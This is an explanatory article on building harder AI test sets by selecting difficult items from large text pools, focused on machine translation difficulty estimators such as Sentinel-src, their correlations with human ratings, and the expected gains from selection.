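# Selecting Hard Test Items from Large Text Collections, and What Can Go Wrong

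## Why look for hard test items, and what makes an item hard?

Hard-item selection is a method of building tests for artificial intelligence systems. An item is one unit of a test, such as a text to translate or a question to answer. Test makers take a large collection of candidate items (the pool), predict or observe which ones current systems get wrong, and keep those. They do this because the best systems now score so close to the maximum on many ordinary tests that the scores carry little information. Researchers have developed the method furthest in machine translation, where text is plentiful and an annual contest supplies human ratings of the results.

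### What a test is for, and how it wears out

Researchers use test sets to learn how good a system is, which of several systems is better, and where a system still fails. A test is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them, and it then serves all three purposes poorly. A system that gets 98 of 100 items right can gain at most two points, however much it improves, and leaves researchers only two errors to study. Two such systems will differ by about one item, so a different sample of items could reverse their ranking.

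Some of the best-known tests of language models have become too easy for the leading models. Several score above 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across dozens of school and university subjects. The developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 report no score on MMLU or on the mathematics test MATH-500, according to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026). This omission is weak evidence that the tests are too easy, since a developer may also drop a test because of cost or marketing.

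Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, tried to measure how common saturation is. They give a score *s* on a test of *n* items a standard error of √(s(1 − s)/√n). They divide the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores by the standard error of that gap to get a ratio R, and define a saturation index as exp(−R²). An index near 1 means that the top five models' scores differ by no more than noise. For example, if the best model scores 93% on a 1,000-item test and the fifth-best scores 91%, the standard error of the gap is 6.8 points, R is 0.29 and the index is 0.92. Of the 60 language-model benchmarks in the study, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more, which counts as high or very high saturation.

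That count of 29 depends heavily on the choice to divide by √n, where the textbook formula divides by *n*. The textbook formula would lower the index in the example to about 0.07. Akhtar and colleagues used the square root so that a few enormous benchmarks would not dominate. When they tried the textbook formula, fewer than a fifth of the benchmarks stayed in the same class, but their order changed little, so the order is safer to quote than the count. The index also doesn't measure how high the scores are, so five models clustered at 40% would get a high value too. Akhtar and colleagues call that case stagnation, and use "saturation" only for clustering near the ceiling.

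If a test is valid and the models have mastered its task, near-perfect scores are the correct result. Saturation is a problem when scores bunch together even though the systems still differ, or still fail, in ways the items cannot detect, as they do in translation.

### How people and programs score a translation

Most texts have many good translations, so a translation test has no answer key. Someone has to judge each output, and the meaning of a score depends on how they judge. The main human method discussed below is Error Span Annotation (ESA). A rater, usually a professional translator, reads the source beside the translation, marks each error as minor or major, and then scores the whole segment (typically a paragraph) from 0 to 100 with those errors fresh in mind. Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) takes more work because the rater also sorts each error into a category, such as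 mistranslation or grammar. The rater doesn't give an overall score. Instead, a formula adds up weighted penalties for the errors, so a flawless translation gets 0.

ESA scores are imprecise. In *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), translators rated English–Japanese output. Two raters of the same translation differed by 15.9 points on average, and when the same rater scored a translation twice, the two scores differed by 5.9. This is partly because a scale without descriptions leaves raters to decide for themselves what an 80 means. The paper's revised protocol adds descriptions, or anchors, to the slider. A score of 85 to 100 means that the meaning is complete and the text needs little or no proofreading, while 45 to 60 means that it is usable only after substantial revision. With the anchors and clearer guidelines, disagreement between raters fell to 13.4 points.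 Averages over hundreds of segments are much steadier than single ratings, but ESA scores from different campaigns are still not fully comparable.

Human rating is also slow, so researchers rely on quality metrics, programs that score outputs automatically. A reference-based metric compares the output with a human translation. A reference-free metric uses only the source text and the output, so it is useful for searching a pool, where most texts have no human translation. Metrics vary considerably in how closely they agree with human raters. *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2026) reproduces figures from the 2026 contest for metrics, in which average agreement with human raters was 0.830 for a general language model acting as a reference-free judge and 0.575 for COMETKiwi22, an older reference-free metric.

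### Saturation in translation, with numbers

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs an annual contest, for which its organisers collect recent texts, gather translations from dozens of systems and pay people to rate them. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024) report in *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that the 2024 ratings, on the 0-to-100 ESA scale, clustered near 100, with a small group near 0. For Czech into Ukrainian, raters found about one major error in every ten segments. In *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty*, Proietti, Perrella and colleagues (2025) found from the same ratings that the best system for each language almost always scored between 90 and 100, and that at least one system scored in that range on almost every source text.

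"Almost always" describes single texts rather than averages. The best machine system's official average ranged from 84.3 for Icelandic to 93.4 for Spanish, because one disastrous segment lowers an average far more than a perfect one can raise it. The description is probably too generous for Icelandic.

Easy test items make systems harder to rank, as the English–Chinese results show. Eight entries, including a professional human translation, averaged between 88.3 and 89.6. A paired significance test still put GPT-4 alone in first place, but its average matched the runner-up's to the first decimal. When the same English texts were translated into Icelandic, ten machine systems averaged between 41.0 and 84.3, and nearly every one differed significantly from its neighbours in the ranking. Kocmi and colleagues suggest that the Icelandic systems varied more in quality. That may be so, but only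 a test that was hard for those systems could have revealed it.

The next year, the organisers instead chose news, speech and social-media texts with a difficulty estimator, a program that predicts an item's difficulty before people have judged any answer to it (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). The best system for a language often scored below 90. The systems, some of the languages and the length of the segments had also changed, so selection alone cannot explain the lower scores.

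A cleaner comparison holds the system fixed. *North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues, September 2026) reports a human evaluation of one strong system on the 2024 and 2026 test sets, using the ESA protocol. The figures are the percentage of segments with at least one major error, and the languages are ordered by the change in percentage points.

| Target language | WMT24 | WMT26 | Change |
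|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish (Mexico) | 14.2 | 34.9 | +20.7 |
| Arabic (Modern Standard) | 19.7 | 34.9 | +15.2 |
| Japanese | 14.6 | 28.9 | +14.3 |
| German | 22.9 | 37.1 | +14.2 |
| Portuguese (Brazil) | 6.6 | 17.5 | +10.9 |
| French | 7.6 | 13.9 | +6.3 |
| Chinese (Simplified) | 14.4 | 18.1 | +3.7 |
| Italian | 11.9 | 11.5 | −0.4 |
| Korean | 29.9 | 19.3 | −10.6 |
| Average | 15.8 | 24.0 | +8.2 |

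On average the newer set produced half as many bad segments again. Italian barely moved, and Korean went clearly the other way.

Kocmi and colleagues caution that the two evaluations took place in different months, with different sets of competing systems and slightly different raters. The anchors on the slider had also changed, but they think this had little effect on the marking of major errors, which is reasonable because raters mark errors before touching the slider. They also disclose that the lead author helps to organise the WMT contest. Segment length should be added to these cautions, because a longer segment has more room for an error. English segments averaged about 38 tokens in WMT24, and the organisers aimed for around 100 words a year later. If WMT26 kept the longer format, part of the rise comes from length. Given this comparison, the newer test is probably harder, at least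 for seven of the nine languages, but how much harder is unclear.

Automatic scores show the same pattern. The *Hy-MT3* report includes results on FLORES-200, an older multilingual test, and on WMT26. The six models with the best overall averages in the report score between 94.6 and 96.8 on FLORES-200 when translating between English and languages other than Chinese, a spread of 2.2 points. On WMT26 the spread is 5.5 points. A second automatic judge gives lower scores on both tests, but the spread still grows, from 1.4 points to 4.3. The judges disagree about which model is best. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash leads on both tests under the first scoring scheme, in which it is one of the two judges. Under the other judge, Claude Opus 5.5 leads on FLORES-200 and Qwen3.8-Max leads on WMT26. Such disagreement is another problem with easy tests. Kocmi and colleagues warn that once real errors become rare,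 score differences on the widely used metric xCOMET depend more on which words the metric favors than on mistakes.

### Difficulty depends on who translates, and into what

Proietti and colleagues define a text's difficulty by how well it is translated. For a text *x*, a translator *m* (a person or a system) and a target language *l*, the difficulty score d(x) is the quality score of *m*'s translation of *x* into *l*, so a lower score means a harder text. In their example, a system translates two texts into the same language, and a human rater gives the first translation 60 points and the second 90. The first text is therefore harder for that system and language.

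Their number is lower for harder texts. Subtracting it from 100 gives the two texts difficulties of 40 and 10, and from here on higher difficulty numbers always mean harder items. Similarly, the difficulty of a question with a right answer is how likely systems are to get it wrong.

A text's difficulty therefore varies, partly with the target language, because a translator has to make different choices in different languages. *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) gives this example: "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." The sentence is short and plain, but the usual Czech word for a nurse is feminine, and Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all used it even though the nurses must be men. The problem would not arise in a language with one word for nurses of either sex.

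Difficulty also depends on the translator. Proietti and colleagues took five translators from WMT24 (one human and four machine systems), ranked the texts by difficulty for each, and compared the rankings with Kendall's tau. With no ties, tau is the number of item pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. If one ranking of four items is A, B, C, D and the other is A, C, B, D, then five of the six pairs agree and one conflicts, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Identical rankings give 1, unrelated rankings about 0 and reversed rankings −1. The study used tau-b, which corrects for ties. The same measure can compare two rankings of systems, such as one from the full pool and one from a small set of hard items.

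The translators agreed little on which texts were hard. The closest pair, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5, had a tau of 0.221, meaning they put roughly 61 in 100 pairs of texts in the same order, where chance would give 50. Between the human and the machines, tau ranged from 0.109 to 0.137. Some of this low agreement must be noise, because when most scores are close to 100, rater disagreement of the size that Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues measured can change the order of the texts. The true agreement is therefore probably higher than these figures. Still, the human agreed less with the machines than GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 did with each other, so whether a text looks hard to a person may be a poor guide to whether a system will fail on it.

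Proietti and colleagues acknowledge that difficulty should ideally be a property of the text alone, independent of any translator. They use the relative definition because their aim is practical: to find texts that current systems translate badly. But a test-maker has to decide whether to include each text, and so needs a single score for it, averaged over systems and often over languages. A sentence that is hard in Czech but easy in other languages could well be left out. The definition also counts anything that lowers the score as difficulty, including a subtle idiom, a garbled source or a rater's mistake.

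### Three routes to a harder test

Random sampling is an inefficient way to find hard texts. After the first stage of training, the model behind *North Small Translate* already translated more than 90% of its training documents without a major error. Raters given a random sample of such documents would spend most of their time checking translations that have no major errors.

Test-makers can get hard items in three ways. They can predict the difficulty of every item in a pool and select those predicted to be hardest. They can run chosen models on the items and discard those the models get right, which is called adversarial filtering. Or they can have people or programs write new items that are meant to be hard, as contributors to the Last Translation Benchmark do.

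A set of items chosen for one property will also differ from the pool in others. The hard texts may be longer, messier, or unusually difficult for the particular models that helped choose them. A low score on such a set then reflects some mixture of these differences and real weakness at the task, and the score alone is not enough to tell how much each contributes.

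## How well can difficulty be predicted from the text alone?

Choosing the hardest texts in a pool requires a difficulty score for every text. A pool can hold millions of texts, too many to pay people to rate translations of them all, so the scores have to come from a difficulty estimator. The estimators that need the least compute use only the source text. Others have a language model grade the text, or translate it several times and score the results. *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* compares these estimators on texts from the 2024 WMT contest, where human ratings show how badly systems did on each text. The best estimator clearly beat chance and got most of the way to the estimated limit for text-only methods, but that limit is very low.

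### Length, rare words and parse trees

The simplest estimators measure a single feature of the text. One such feature is length, counted in tokens (words and punctuation marks), on the theory that a longer text offers more chances for error. Another is word rarity. A program looks up how often each word occurs in a large reference corpus, averages the frequencies and reverses the sign, so that rarer words raise the score.

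The third feature is the height of the parse tree. A parser links each word to the word it depends on, with the main verb at the top, and the estimator counts the levels. In "The old dog slept", "dog" depends on "slept", and "The" and "old" depend on "dog", which makes three levels. Nested clauses add more levels.

These measures take almost no compute, but they miss many difficult texts. The sentence about two nurses who share the men's 100m record is short, has a simple structure and contains no rare words. It would probably score as easy on all three measures, even though three leading systems mistranslated it into Czech.

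### Estimators trained on human ratings

A trained estimator learns from past ratings which features of a text predict difficulty. In *PreQuEL*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2022) were the first to define predicting translation quality from the source text as a separate task. For each language pair, they took 7,000 source sentences with human ratings of one system's translations. They trained RoBERTa-large, a pretrained text encoder, to predict the rating from the source sentence alone.

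For English into German, the source-only model's predictions had a correlation of 0.196 with the ratings, compared with 0.135 for text length. (These figures are Pearson's r, which measures linear agreement and also runs from −1 to 1.) Extra training on automatic metric scores raised the model's correlation to 0.336. A similar model that also read the translations reached only 0.381. For Estonian into English, the source-only model without the extra training reached 0.602, while text length reached just 0.050.

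Nearly all the German translations had high ratings, so there was little variation to predict, while the Estonian ratings varied widely. This is a problem for test-makers because prediction worked better for Estonian, where the test was less saturated and a harder one was less needed.

Sentinel-src, the estimator that did best on the WMT24 data, was originally built to test how well a translation metric could perform using shortcuts alone. In *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, Perrella, Proietti and colleagues (2024) suspected that trained quality metrics were taking such shortcuts, for instance by giving long texts low scores regardless of the translation. They therefore designed Sentinel-src so that it never receives the translation.

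Perrella and colleagues tested Sentinel-src, which uses only the source text, on Chinese–English data from WMT23. When they pooled all the translations and measured agreement with human ratings, it landed in the fourth-ranked group of metrics, ahead of the widely used COMET and of GEMBA-MQM, which prompts GPT-4. When they compared only translations of the same source, it fell to the bottom group, because it gives all of them the same score. Its scores also correlated at 0.750 with those of XCOMET-Ensemble, the top metric that year, higher than the 0.650 correlation between XCOMET-Ensemble and the human ratings.

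Sentinel-src predicts translation quality from the source text alone, which disqualifies it as a metric but is what a difficulty estimator needs to do. If long or idiomatic texts tend to get worse translations, length and idiom are useful for predicting difficulty, even though they are poor reasons to mark down a particular translation. Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that a source-only model could in principle simulate the translation system, so its success need not come from flaws in the data. However, there is little sign that current estimators do anything so sophisticated. In their German experiment, predicted quality correlated with sentence length at −0.289, compared with −0.131 for human ratings, so the model had learned a real pattern but exaggerated it.

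When reused this way, Sentinel-src predicts which texts past systems got low scores on, so its predictions will become outdated if newer systems stop failing on those texts. It also relies on the same shortcuts as trained quality metrics, so agreement between Sentinel-src and such a metric is weak evidence that a text is hard.

The model is fairly small. It puts a feedforward network on top of XLM-RoBERTa large, a multilingual text encoder, and outputs one number. Perrella and colleagues trained it first on Direct Assessment scores, in which raters give a translation 0 to 100 without marking errors, and then on MQM scores. Training minimises the squared difference between the prediction and each human score. The same source text appears many times with different scores because many systems translated it. If a text's translations got 95, 90 and 40, the prediction that minimises squared error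 is their average, 75. The model therefore learns to predict expected quality across systems, and reversing the sign gives a difficulty score.

For the 2025 comparison, Proietti and colleagues retrained it on ratings up to WMT23 and called the result Sentinel-src-24. Training took about four hours on one consumer graphics card. A later version, Sentinel-src-25, was also trained on the WMT24 ratings, so WMT24 is not a fair test of it.

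*Translation Difficulty Estimators*, the page by Proietti, Perrella and colleagues that accompanies the released models, gives two examples of Sentinel-src-25's output. "Please sign the form." gets 0.560, and "He spilled the beans, then backpedaled—talk about mixed signals!" gets −0.084. Lower scores indicate harder sentences, so the second is the harder one. Only the order of the scores matters, since they are not on the 0-to-100 rating scale.

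PreCOMET also starts from XLM-RoBERTa but has a different training target. Zouhar, Cui and Sachan (2025), in *How to Select Datapoints for Efficient Human Evaluation of NLG Models?*, wanted to save money on human rating by finding a small set of items that ranks systems as the full set would. They trained PreCOMET on about 50,000 source texts from WMT contests before 2023. One version predicts how much different systems' translations of a text will differ from each other. Another predicts difficulty as defined by item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing. Their model of the score that system *m* gets on item *x* is

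r = c / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the system's ability, b is the item's difficulty, a is how sharply the item separates weaker systems from stronger ones, and c is the highest possible expected score on the item. With a and c both set to 1, a system whose ability equals the item's difficulty has an expected score of 0.5, and one whose ability is a point higher has an expected score of 0.73. Unlike a plain average, this definition distinguishes a text that is hard for every system from one that happened to be given to weak systems.

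### Asking a language model, or a crowd of them

A language model can also grade a text directly. Proietti and colleagues had GPT-4o and Cohere's Command A estimate the language proficiency a translator would need. They prompted the models to consider vocabulary, grammar, density of meaning and specialist knowledge, explain their reasoning, and finish with a number from 0 to 120. The scale follows the Common European Framework of Reference (CEFR), the six-level system that language schools use. A score of 0 to 20 is A1, for beginners, and 101 to 120 is C2, for mastery. A second version of the prompt also names the target language.

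The artificial crowd comes closest to the definition of difficulty because it is based on actual translations of the text. Proietti and colleagues used four models: Gemma 3, Qwen2.5, Command A and NLLB, a dedicated translation model. Each model translates the text into the target language. A reference-free metric, either XCOMET or MetricX, scores the four translations, and the average is the text's predicted quality. For example, scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.55 average 0.80, which gives a difficulty of 0.20.

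Strictly speaking, using a crowd of models is no longer prediction from the text alone. It also depends on the target language and takes far more compute, since large models must translate every text in the pool four times, and each translation must be scored. The resulting test can also be unfairly hard for the models in the crowd.

School exam makers traditionally include new, unscored questions in real exams to see how many students answer them correctly. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* describes how researchers try to avoid this step by predicting difficulty from a question's wording. *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026) tests three ways to do this. The first passes the question, sometimes with the correct answer, through a text encoder and a regression model. The second asks a language model to estimate the percentage of students who will answer correctly. The third uses a language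 model to simulate a class of individual students, marks their answers against the key, and fits an item response model to the results.

The simulated classroom is an artificial crowd with one advantage over the one used in translation. Its questions have an answer key, so no quality metric has to judge the answers. It also has a different target, which is difficulty for students. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) explains that classical test theory defines a question's difficulty by the proportion of test-takers who answer it correctly. An estimator that predicts student failure well could still be a poor guide to the questions that language models get wrong.

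### How to score an estimator

Proietti and colleagues measure success with a statistic they call Difficulty Estimation Correlation (DEC). It applies Kendall's tau to one system at a time:

DEC = (1/|L|) Σₗ (1/|Mₗ|) Σₘ τ_b(D̂ₘₗ, Dₘₗ)

L is the set of target languages, and Mₗ is the set of systems that translate into language *l*. Dₘₗ lists the actual difficulty of every text for system *m* in that language, taken from human ratings, and D̂ₘₗ lists the predicted difficulties. Tau compares the two orderings. The formula averages tau over the systems for each language, then averages those results over the languages.

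For example, suppose a language has three texts, which form three pairs, and two systems. If the prediction puts two pairs in the right order and one in the wrong order for the first system, tau is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. If it puts all three in the right order for the second system, tau is 1. The average for that language is 0.67.

Difficulty estimators are tested by comparing texts translated by the same system, because systems differ in quality. If a weak system had a difficulty of 30 on an easy text and a strong system had 10 on a hard one, comparing across systems would count the easy text as harder and penalise an estimator that ranked the two correctly. Comparing different translations of the same text wouldn't work because a text-only estimator gives them all the same score. Perrella and colleagues recommend that comparison for quality metrics because it stops features of the source from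 helping.

### Results on the WMT24 texts

The full data cover 11 language directions, with 11 to 19 machine and human translations of each text. The main results use ESA ratings, which exist for nine of the directions. MQM ratings cover three (English into German, English into Spanish, and Japanese into Chinese). The first row below gives the limit for text-only methods, estimated from the human ratings.

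| Method | DEC (ESA) | DEC (MQM) |
|---|---|---|
| Text-only limit | 0.224 | 0.404 |
| Sentinel-src-24 | 0.182 | 0.246 |
| Artificial crowd, XCOMET | 0.177 | 0.207 |
| Sentinel-src, original version | 0.175 | 0.235 |
| Artificial crowd, MetricX | 0.166 | 0.185 |
| PreCOMET, difficulty | 0.153 | 0.169 |
| PreCOMET, diversity | 0.142 | 0.167 |
| Text length | 0.121 | 0.222 |
| Command A, target language named | 0.104 | 0.120 |
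| GPT-4o, target language named | 0.080 | 0.090 |
| Parse-tree height | 0.080 | 0.170 |
| GPT-4o, text only | 0.077 | 0.090 |
| Command A, text only | 0.072 | 0.114 |
| Random | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| Word rarity | −0.040 | −0.052 |

On the ESA ratings, Sentinel-src-24 scores about one and a half times as high as text length and matches an artificial crowd of large models with a tiny fraction of the compute. On the MQM ratings, its lead over text length is small, though statistically significant (0.246 against 0.222), and text length beats both versions of the artificial crowd. Sentinel-src-24 ranks first among the estimators on both sets of ratings, but how much it improves on a word count depends on the method people used to rate the translations.

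The language-model judges predict difficulty less well than text length does in both columns. This result is old, and a current model might do better than GPT-4o. The prompt may also be part of the problem, because it has the model rate how skilled a translator must be, and machines may commonly have skills that few people have.

Word rarity predicts difficulty slightly worse than chance. One likely reason is that very common words such as "the" dominate an average of word frequencies, so a text without them, such as a single name, counts as extremely rare. Sentinel-src, by contrast, ranks the one-word text "Washington" among the easiest in the set.

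Proietti and colleagues also read 200 texts that Sentinel-src-25 had rated hardest or easiest. The hard ones often had complex constructions, reported speech or the clipped grammar of headlines, as in "Alex Bregman Predicted To Betray Astros, Sign With Shocking Blue Jays." The easy ones were mostly single words or strings of simple sentences. They conclude that the scores fit human intuition well. This agreement is reassuring but weak evidence, because Sentinel-src-25 had already been trained on the WMT24 ratings and nobody checked the readers' impressions against a blind ranking.

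### Why the limit is so low

The limit of 0.224 comes from what Proietti and colleagues call an oracle, which predicts each text's difficulty by averaging its actual human scores over all systems and target languages. No real estimator could have these scores in advance. Even so, the oracle puts only about 61 in 100 pairs of texts in the right order for a given system, where random guessing would get 50.

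Part of the loss comes from the target language. *Translationese as a Rational Response to Translation Task Difficulty* (2026) divides a translator's difficulty into understanding the source and transferring it into the other language. A text-only score can reflect transfer difficulty only as an average over target languages, which may not describe any of them well. In the *PreQuEL* data, human ratings for the same English sentences translated into German and into Chinese had a correlation of 0.08.

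An oracle that averages over systems but keeps the languages separate reaches 0.301. This somewhat overstates the gain, because each average covers only a dozen or so systems and includes the rating it is used to predict. Still, predicting difficulty separately for each language would probably help. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' German model correlated at 0.377 with German ratings and 0.260 with Chinese ones, while their Chinese model correlated at 0.577 with Chinese ratings and 0.140 with German ones. Sentinel-src gives one score for all languages, so it can't reflect these differences.

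Most of the gap between 0.301 and a perfect 1 exists because systems fail on different texts, not because of language. The low agreement among the five WMT24 translators showed this. The six pairs of machines had taus of 0.151 to 0.221, and all of them agreed more than any machine did with the human (0.137 at most). The machine pairs average 0.181, almost exactly Sentinel-src-24's 0.182, so that score is better than it first appears. Its predictions are roughly as useful for telling where a system will fail as a full set of human ratings for another system.

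Rater noise accounts for some of the rest, though nobody has measured how much. In the "true crowd" comparison, XCOMET scores the same translations that the raters judged, yet it reaches only 0.221, just 0.04 more than a model that never receives a translation. The gain is probably small both because XCOMET relies heavily on the source text, as Perrella and colleagues' work suggests, and because single human ratings are too erratic for anything to predict well.

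The limit depends on the data. It is 0.404 on the MQM ratings, but it varies by language pair. For Japanese into Chinese it is 0.503, and averaging over languages loses nothing there because there is only one target language. For English into Spanish, where the best systems made hardly any errors, it is 0.221. Sentinel-src-24 achieves 81% of the limit on the ESA ratings but only 61% on the MQM ratings, so the claim that text-only prediction is nearly as good as it can get depends on the ESA figures.

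### Two later tests

Newer studies report both higher and lower correlations, depending on how quality is measured. *Hindsight Quality Prediction Experiments in Multi-Candidate Human-Post-Edited Machine Translation* (Marmonier, Sagot and Bawden, 2026) used 6,028 English segments from Wikipedia, each with nine machine translations into French and a final version that people produced by correcting machine output. Two Sentinel-src models predicted COMET scores with a tau of 0.30 to 0.46, far above anything in the WMT24 comparison. The correlation was only 0.05 to 0.16 when they predicted how much editing was needed to turn each translation into the final version. Text length was a fair predictor of COMET scores but had almost no relation to the amount of editing.

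Marmonier and colleagues suspect that the high figures are partly an artefact, since Sentinel-src and COMET share an architecture and probably much of their training data. The low figures are not necessarily accurate either, because the editing measure divides the number of edits by the length of the text. A text twice as long with twice as many errors counts as no harder, so the measure largely removes the effect of length. The WMT24 figures are based on human ratings, so they avoid the overlap between Sentinel-src and COMET and remain the better guide.

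The most consistent predictor of editing in that study was how low a probability a small translation model assigned to its own output, with a tau of 0.14 to 0.16 for most systems. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had earlier used GPT-2 to measure how improbable the English source was, and found a correlation of only 0.06 with human ratings. The two results use different data and statistics, but they are consistent with the idea that transfer into the target language causes more difficulty than understanding the source.

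Reading level is a more useful predictor than the results from language-model judges suggested. *COMPLEXITYMT* (Imperial, Liang and colleagues, 2026) ran texts that already had a trusted CEFR level through five translation systems, including GPT-5.4 and Google Translate. For whole English documents, the level correlated with COMET scores at about −0.47, so more advanced texts tended to get worse translations. The correlation was −0.34 for French documents and only −0.13 for Dutch. A second metric, which prompts GPT-5.4 for a score, gave similar results for English and French, so a quirk of COMET can't fully explain the correlations in those languages.

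For single sentences, the pattern held in English and Arabic, but in Russian more advanced sentences got higher COMET scores. Imperial and colleagues had no human ratings of the translations, and they report Spearman correlations, which are usually larger than Kendall's tau on the same data, so their result doesn't overturn the WMT24 ranking of methods. It does suggest that the judges did poorly more because they graded short passages, or graded them badly, than because of a flaw in the idea that advanced texts are harder to translate.

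### What a correlation of 0.18 can do

A tau of 0.182 means that Sentinel-src-24 correctly orders about 59 in 100 pairs of texts by difficulty for a given system. That is too unreliable to show whether a particular text is hard, but a test-maker only needs the collection as a whole to be harder and can discard most of the pool.

Suppose predicted and actual difficulty both follow a bell curve and their tau is 0.182. Their ordinary correlation is then about 0.28, so the prediction accounts for about 8% of the variation in difficulty. If the test-maker keeps the quarter of the pool with the highest predictions, about 64% of those texts will be harder than the pool's median text, against 50% for a random sample. If the pool is big enough to keep only the top 1%, the share rises to about 78%. These percentages are rough, because real ratings bunch up near 100 instead of following a bell curve.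 But selection also found harder texts in practice on WMT24, where the quarter that Sentinel-src-24 marked as hardest had an average human score of 79.1, against 84.4 for the whole set.

Even in the favorable case, more than a fifth of the selected texts would be easier than the median. The difficulty score also doesn't indicate why a text is hard, so someone still has to read a low-scoring translation of a selected text to find out what went wrong.

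The larger risk is that the pool differs from the estimator's training data. Zouhar and colleagues warn that learned estimators such as PreCOMET only work on new items that resemble that data. The WMT24 texts do, since they come from the same contest and people had vetted them. A web crawl contains product listings, broken markup and forum slang, and a search for the top 1% will favor the texts with the most extreme predictions, even if those predictions are wrong. Before trusting the estimator on a new kind of text, a test-maker should have people rate translations of a small selected sample and a small random one.

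## How is a hard test set drawn from a large pool of texts?

In the basic procedure, a test-maker runs a difficulty estimator on every text in the pool, sorts the texts by predicted difficulty, and keeps as many of the hardest as the budget allows people to translate and rate. If the pool has 50,000 texts and the budget covers 500, the test-maker keeps the top 1%.

Sorting requires one score per text, which Sentinel-src provides. An artificial crowd gives each text a separate score for every model and target language, so *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* averages each text's scores across models and languages before sorting. This produces a single list, so translators into every language work on the same source texts.

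Fixing the number of texts can also raise costs. On the WMT24 texts, Sentinel-src's predicted difficulty correlates with length at 0.66, while actual difficulty, averaged over systems and languages, correlates with length at only 0.22. The B texts with the highest predicted difficulty will therefore be longer than they need to be, and people will take longer to translate and rate them. Fixing the number of words instead avoids this.

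### A trial on the WMT24 texts

Proietti and colleagues tried the procedure on texts whose translations people had already rated, so they could check how hard each selected set was. The pool was the WMT24 test set, with 634 English segments translated into eight languages and 1,954 Czech segments translated into Ukrainian. For each method, they kept subsets of various sizes and computed the average human score of the translations and the share that raters gave a perfect score. Both should fall as the texts get harder.

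Random selection and an oracle served as reference points for the estimators. The oracle sorts the texts by their actual average human scores, so no other single list could give a lower average score. At the subset sizes tested, the texts chosen by text length or by the language-model judge had average scores close to those of randomly selected texts. Sentinel-src-24 and the artificial crowd came closer to the oracle.

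The table gives the results for the hardest 25%. More negative MQM scores are worse.

| Selection method | Average ESA score | Perfect ESA scores | Average MQM score | Perfect MQM scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 84.4 | 21.0% | −2.5 | 58.8% |
| Command A, target language named | 83.0 | 16.1% | −3.1 | 51.1% |
| Text length | 82.7 | 14.1% | −4.5 | 43.6% |
| Sentinel-src-24 | 79.1 | 12.1% | −5.1 | 39.6% |
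| Artificial crowd, XCOMET | 78.3 | 13.3% | −4.4 | 43.8% |
| Oracle, one list for all languages | 74.9 | 13.3% | −6.6 | 32.7% |
| Oracle, one list per language | 71.6 | 11.4% | −6.8 | 30.5% |

Selecting texts with Sentinel-src-24 lowered the average ESA score by 5.3 points. An oracle that picked the best single list would have lowered it by 9.5. Sentinel-src-24 therefore achieved 56% of the possible drop, whereas it reached 81% of the limit in rank correlation. The comparison with the oracle is slightly unfair to Sentinel-src-24, because the oracle sorts texts by the same ratings used to measure the drop. Some of the oracle's "hard" texts scored low only because they happened to get harsh raters.

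Selecting by text length barely lowered the average ESA score but cut the share of perfect scores by a third. A long text gives a system more chances to make a small mistake and lose its perfect 100, but the translation is apparently not much more likely to be very poor. Length does far better on the MQM scale, where it slightly beats the artificial crowd in both columns. MQM adds up the penalties for all errors, so a long text with the usual rate of errors gets a worse score than a short one.

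The texts Sentinel-src-24 selects also get fewer perfect ESA scores than those the single-list oracle selects. This is possible because the oracle minimises only the average score. If half the systems score 100 on a text and the other half score 30, the average is 65. The oracle therefore selects that text before one on which every system scores 85, even though no system translated the second text perfectly.

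### How much harder can selection make a test?

The WMT24 trial could keep no less than a sizeable share of a small pool. A formula from statistics gives a rough idea of what a larger pool would add. Measure predicted and true difficulty in standard deviations from the pool's average, and suppose that the two follow a joint bell curve with correlation r. A text whose prediction is q standard deviations above average then has an expected true difficulty of r × q, since part of what makes a prediction extreme is error. If the test-maker keeps the top fraction p of the pool, the average true difficulty of the kept texts is

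gain = r × i(p)

where i(p) is the average prediction among the kept texts. For a bell curve, i(p) equals the height of the curve at the cut-off divided by p. The cut-off for the top 10% is 1.282 standard deviations above average, where the curve's height is 0.1755, so i(10%) is 1.755. For the top 1% it is 2.665.

Sentinel-src-24's tau of 0.182 corresponds to an r of about 0.28, by the formula r = sin(πτ/2). The gains at this r are listed below, with the pool size needed for a test of 500 texts.

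| Share kept | Pool needed for 500 texts | i(p) | Gain in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2,000 | 1.271 | 0.36 |
| 10% | 5,000 | 1.755 | 0.49 |
| 1% | 50,000 | 2.665 | 0.75 |
| 0.1% | 500,000 | 3.367 | 0.94 |

Each tenfold increase in the pool adds less to the gain than the one before. Doubling r to 0.56 would raise the gain from the top 10% to 0.98, slightly more than the present estimator would achieve with a pool a hundred times as large. Past a certain pool size, improving the estimator therefore raises the gain more than enlarging the pool does.

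Converting these gains into points requires the standard deviation of the scores. Keeping the top quarter selected by Sentinel-src-24 lowered the average by 5.3 points, which matches the formula if a system's scores have a standard deviation of about 15. With that standard deviation, keeping the top 10% would lower the average by about 7 points, and keeping the top 1% would lower it by about 11, from 84 to roughly 73.

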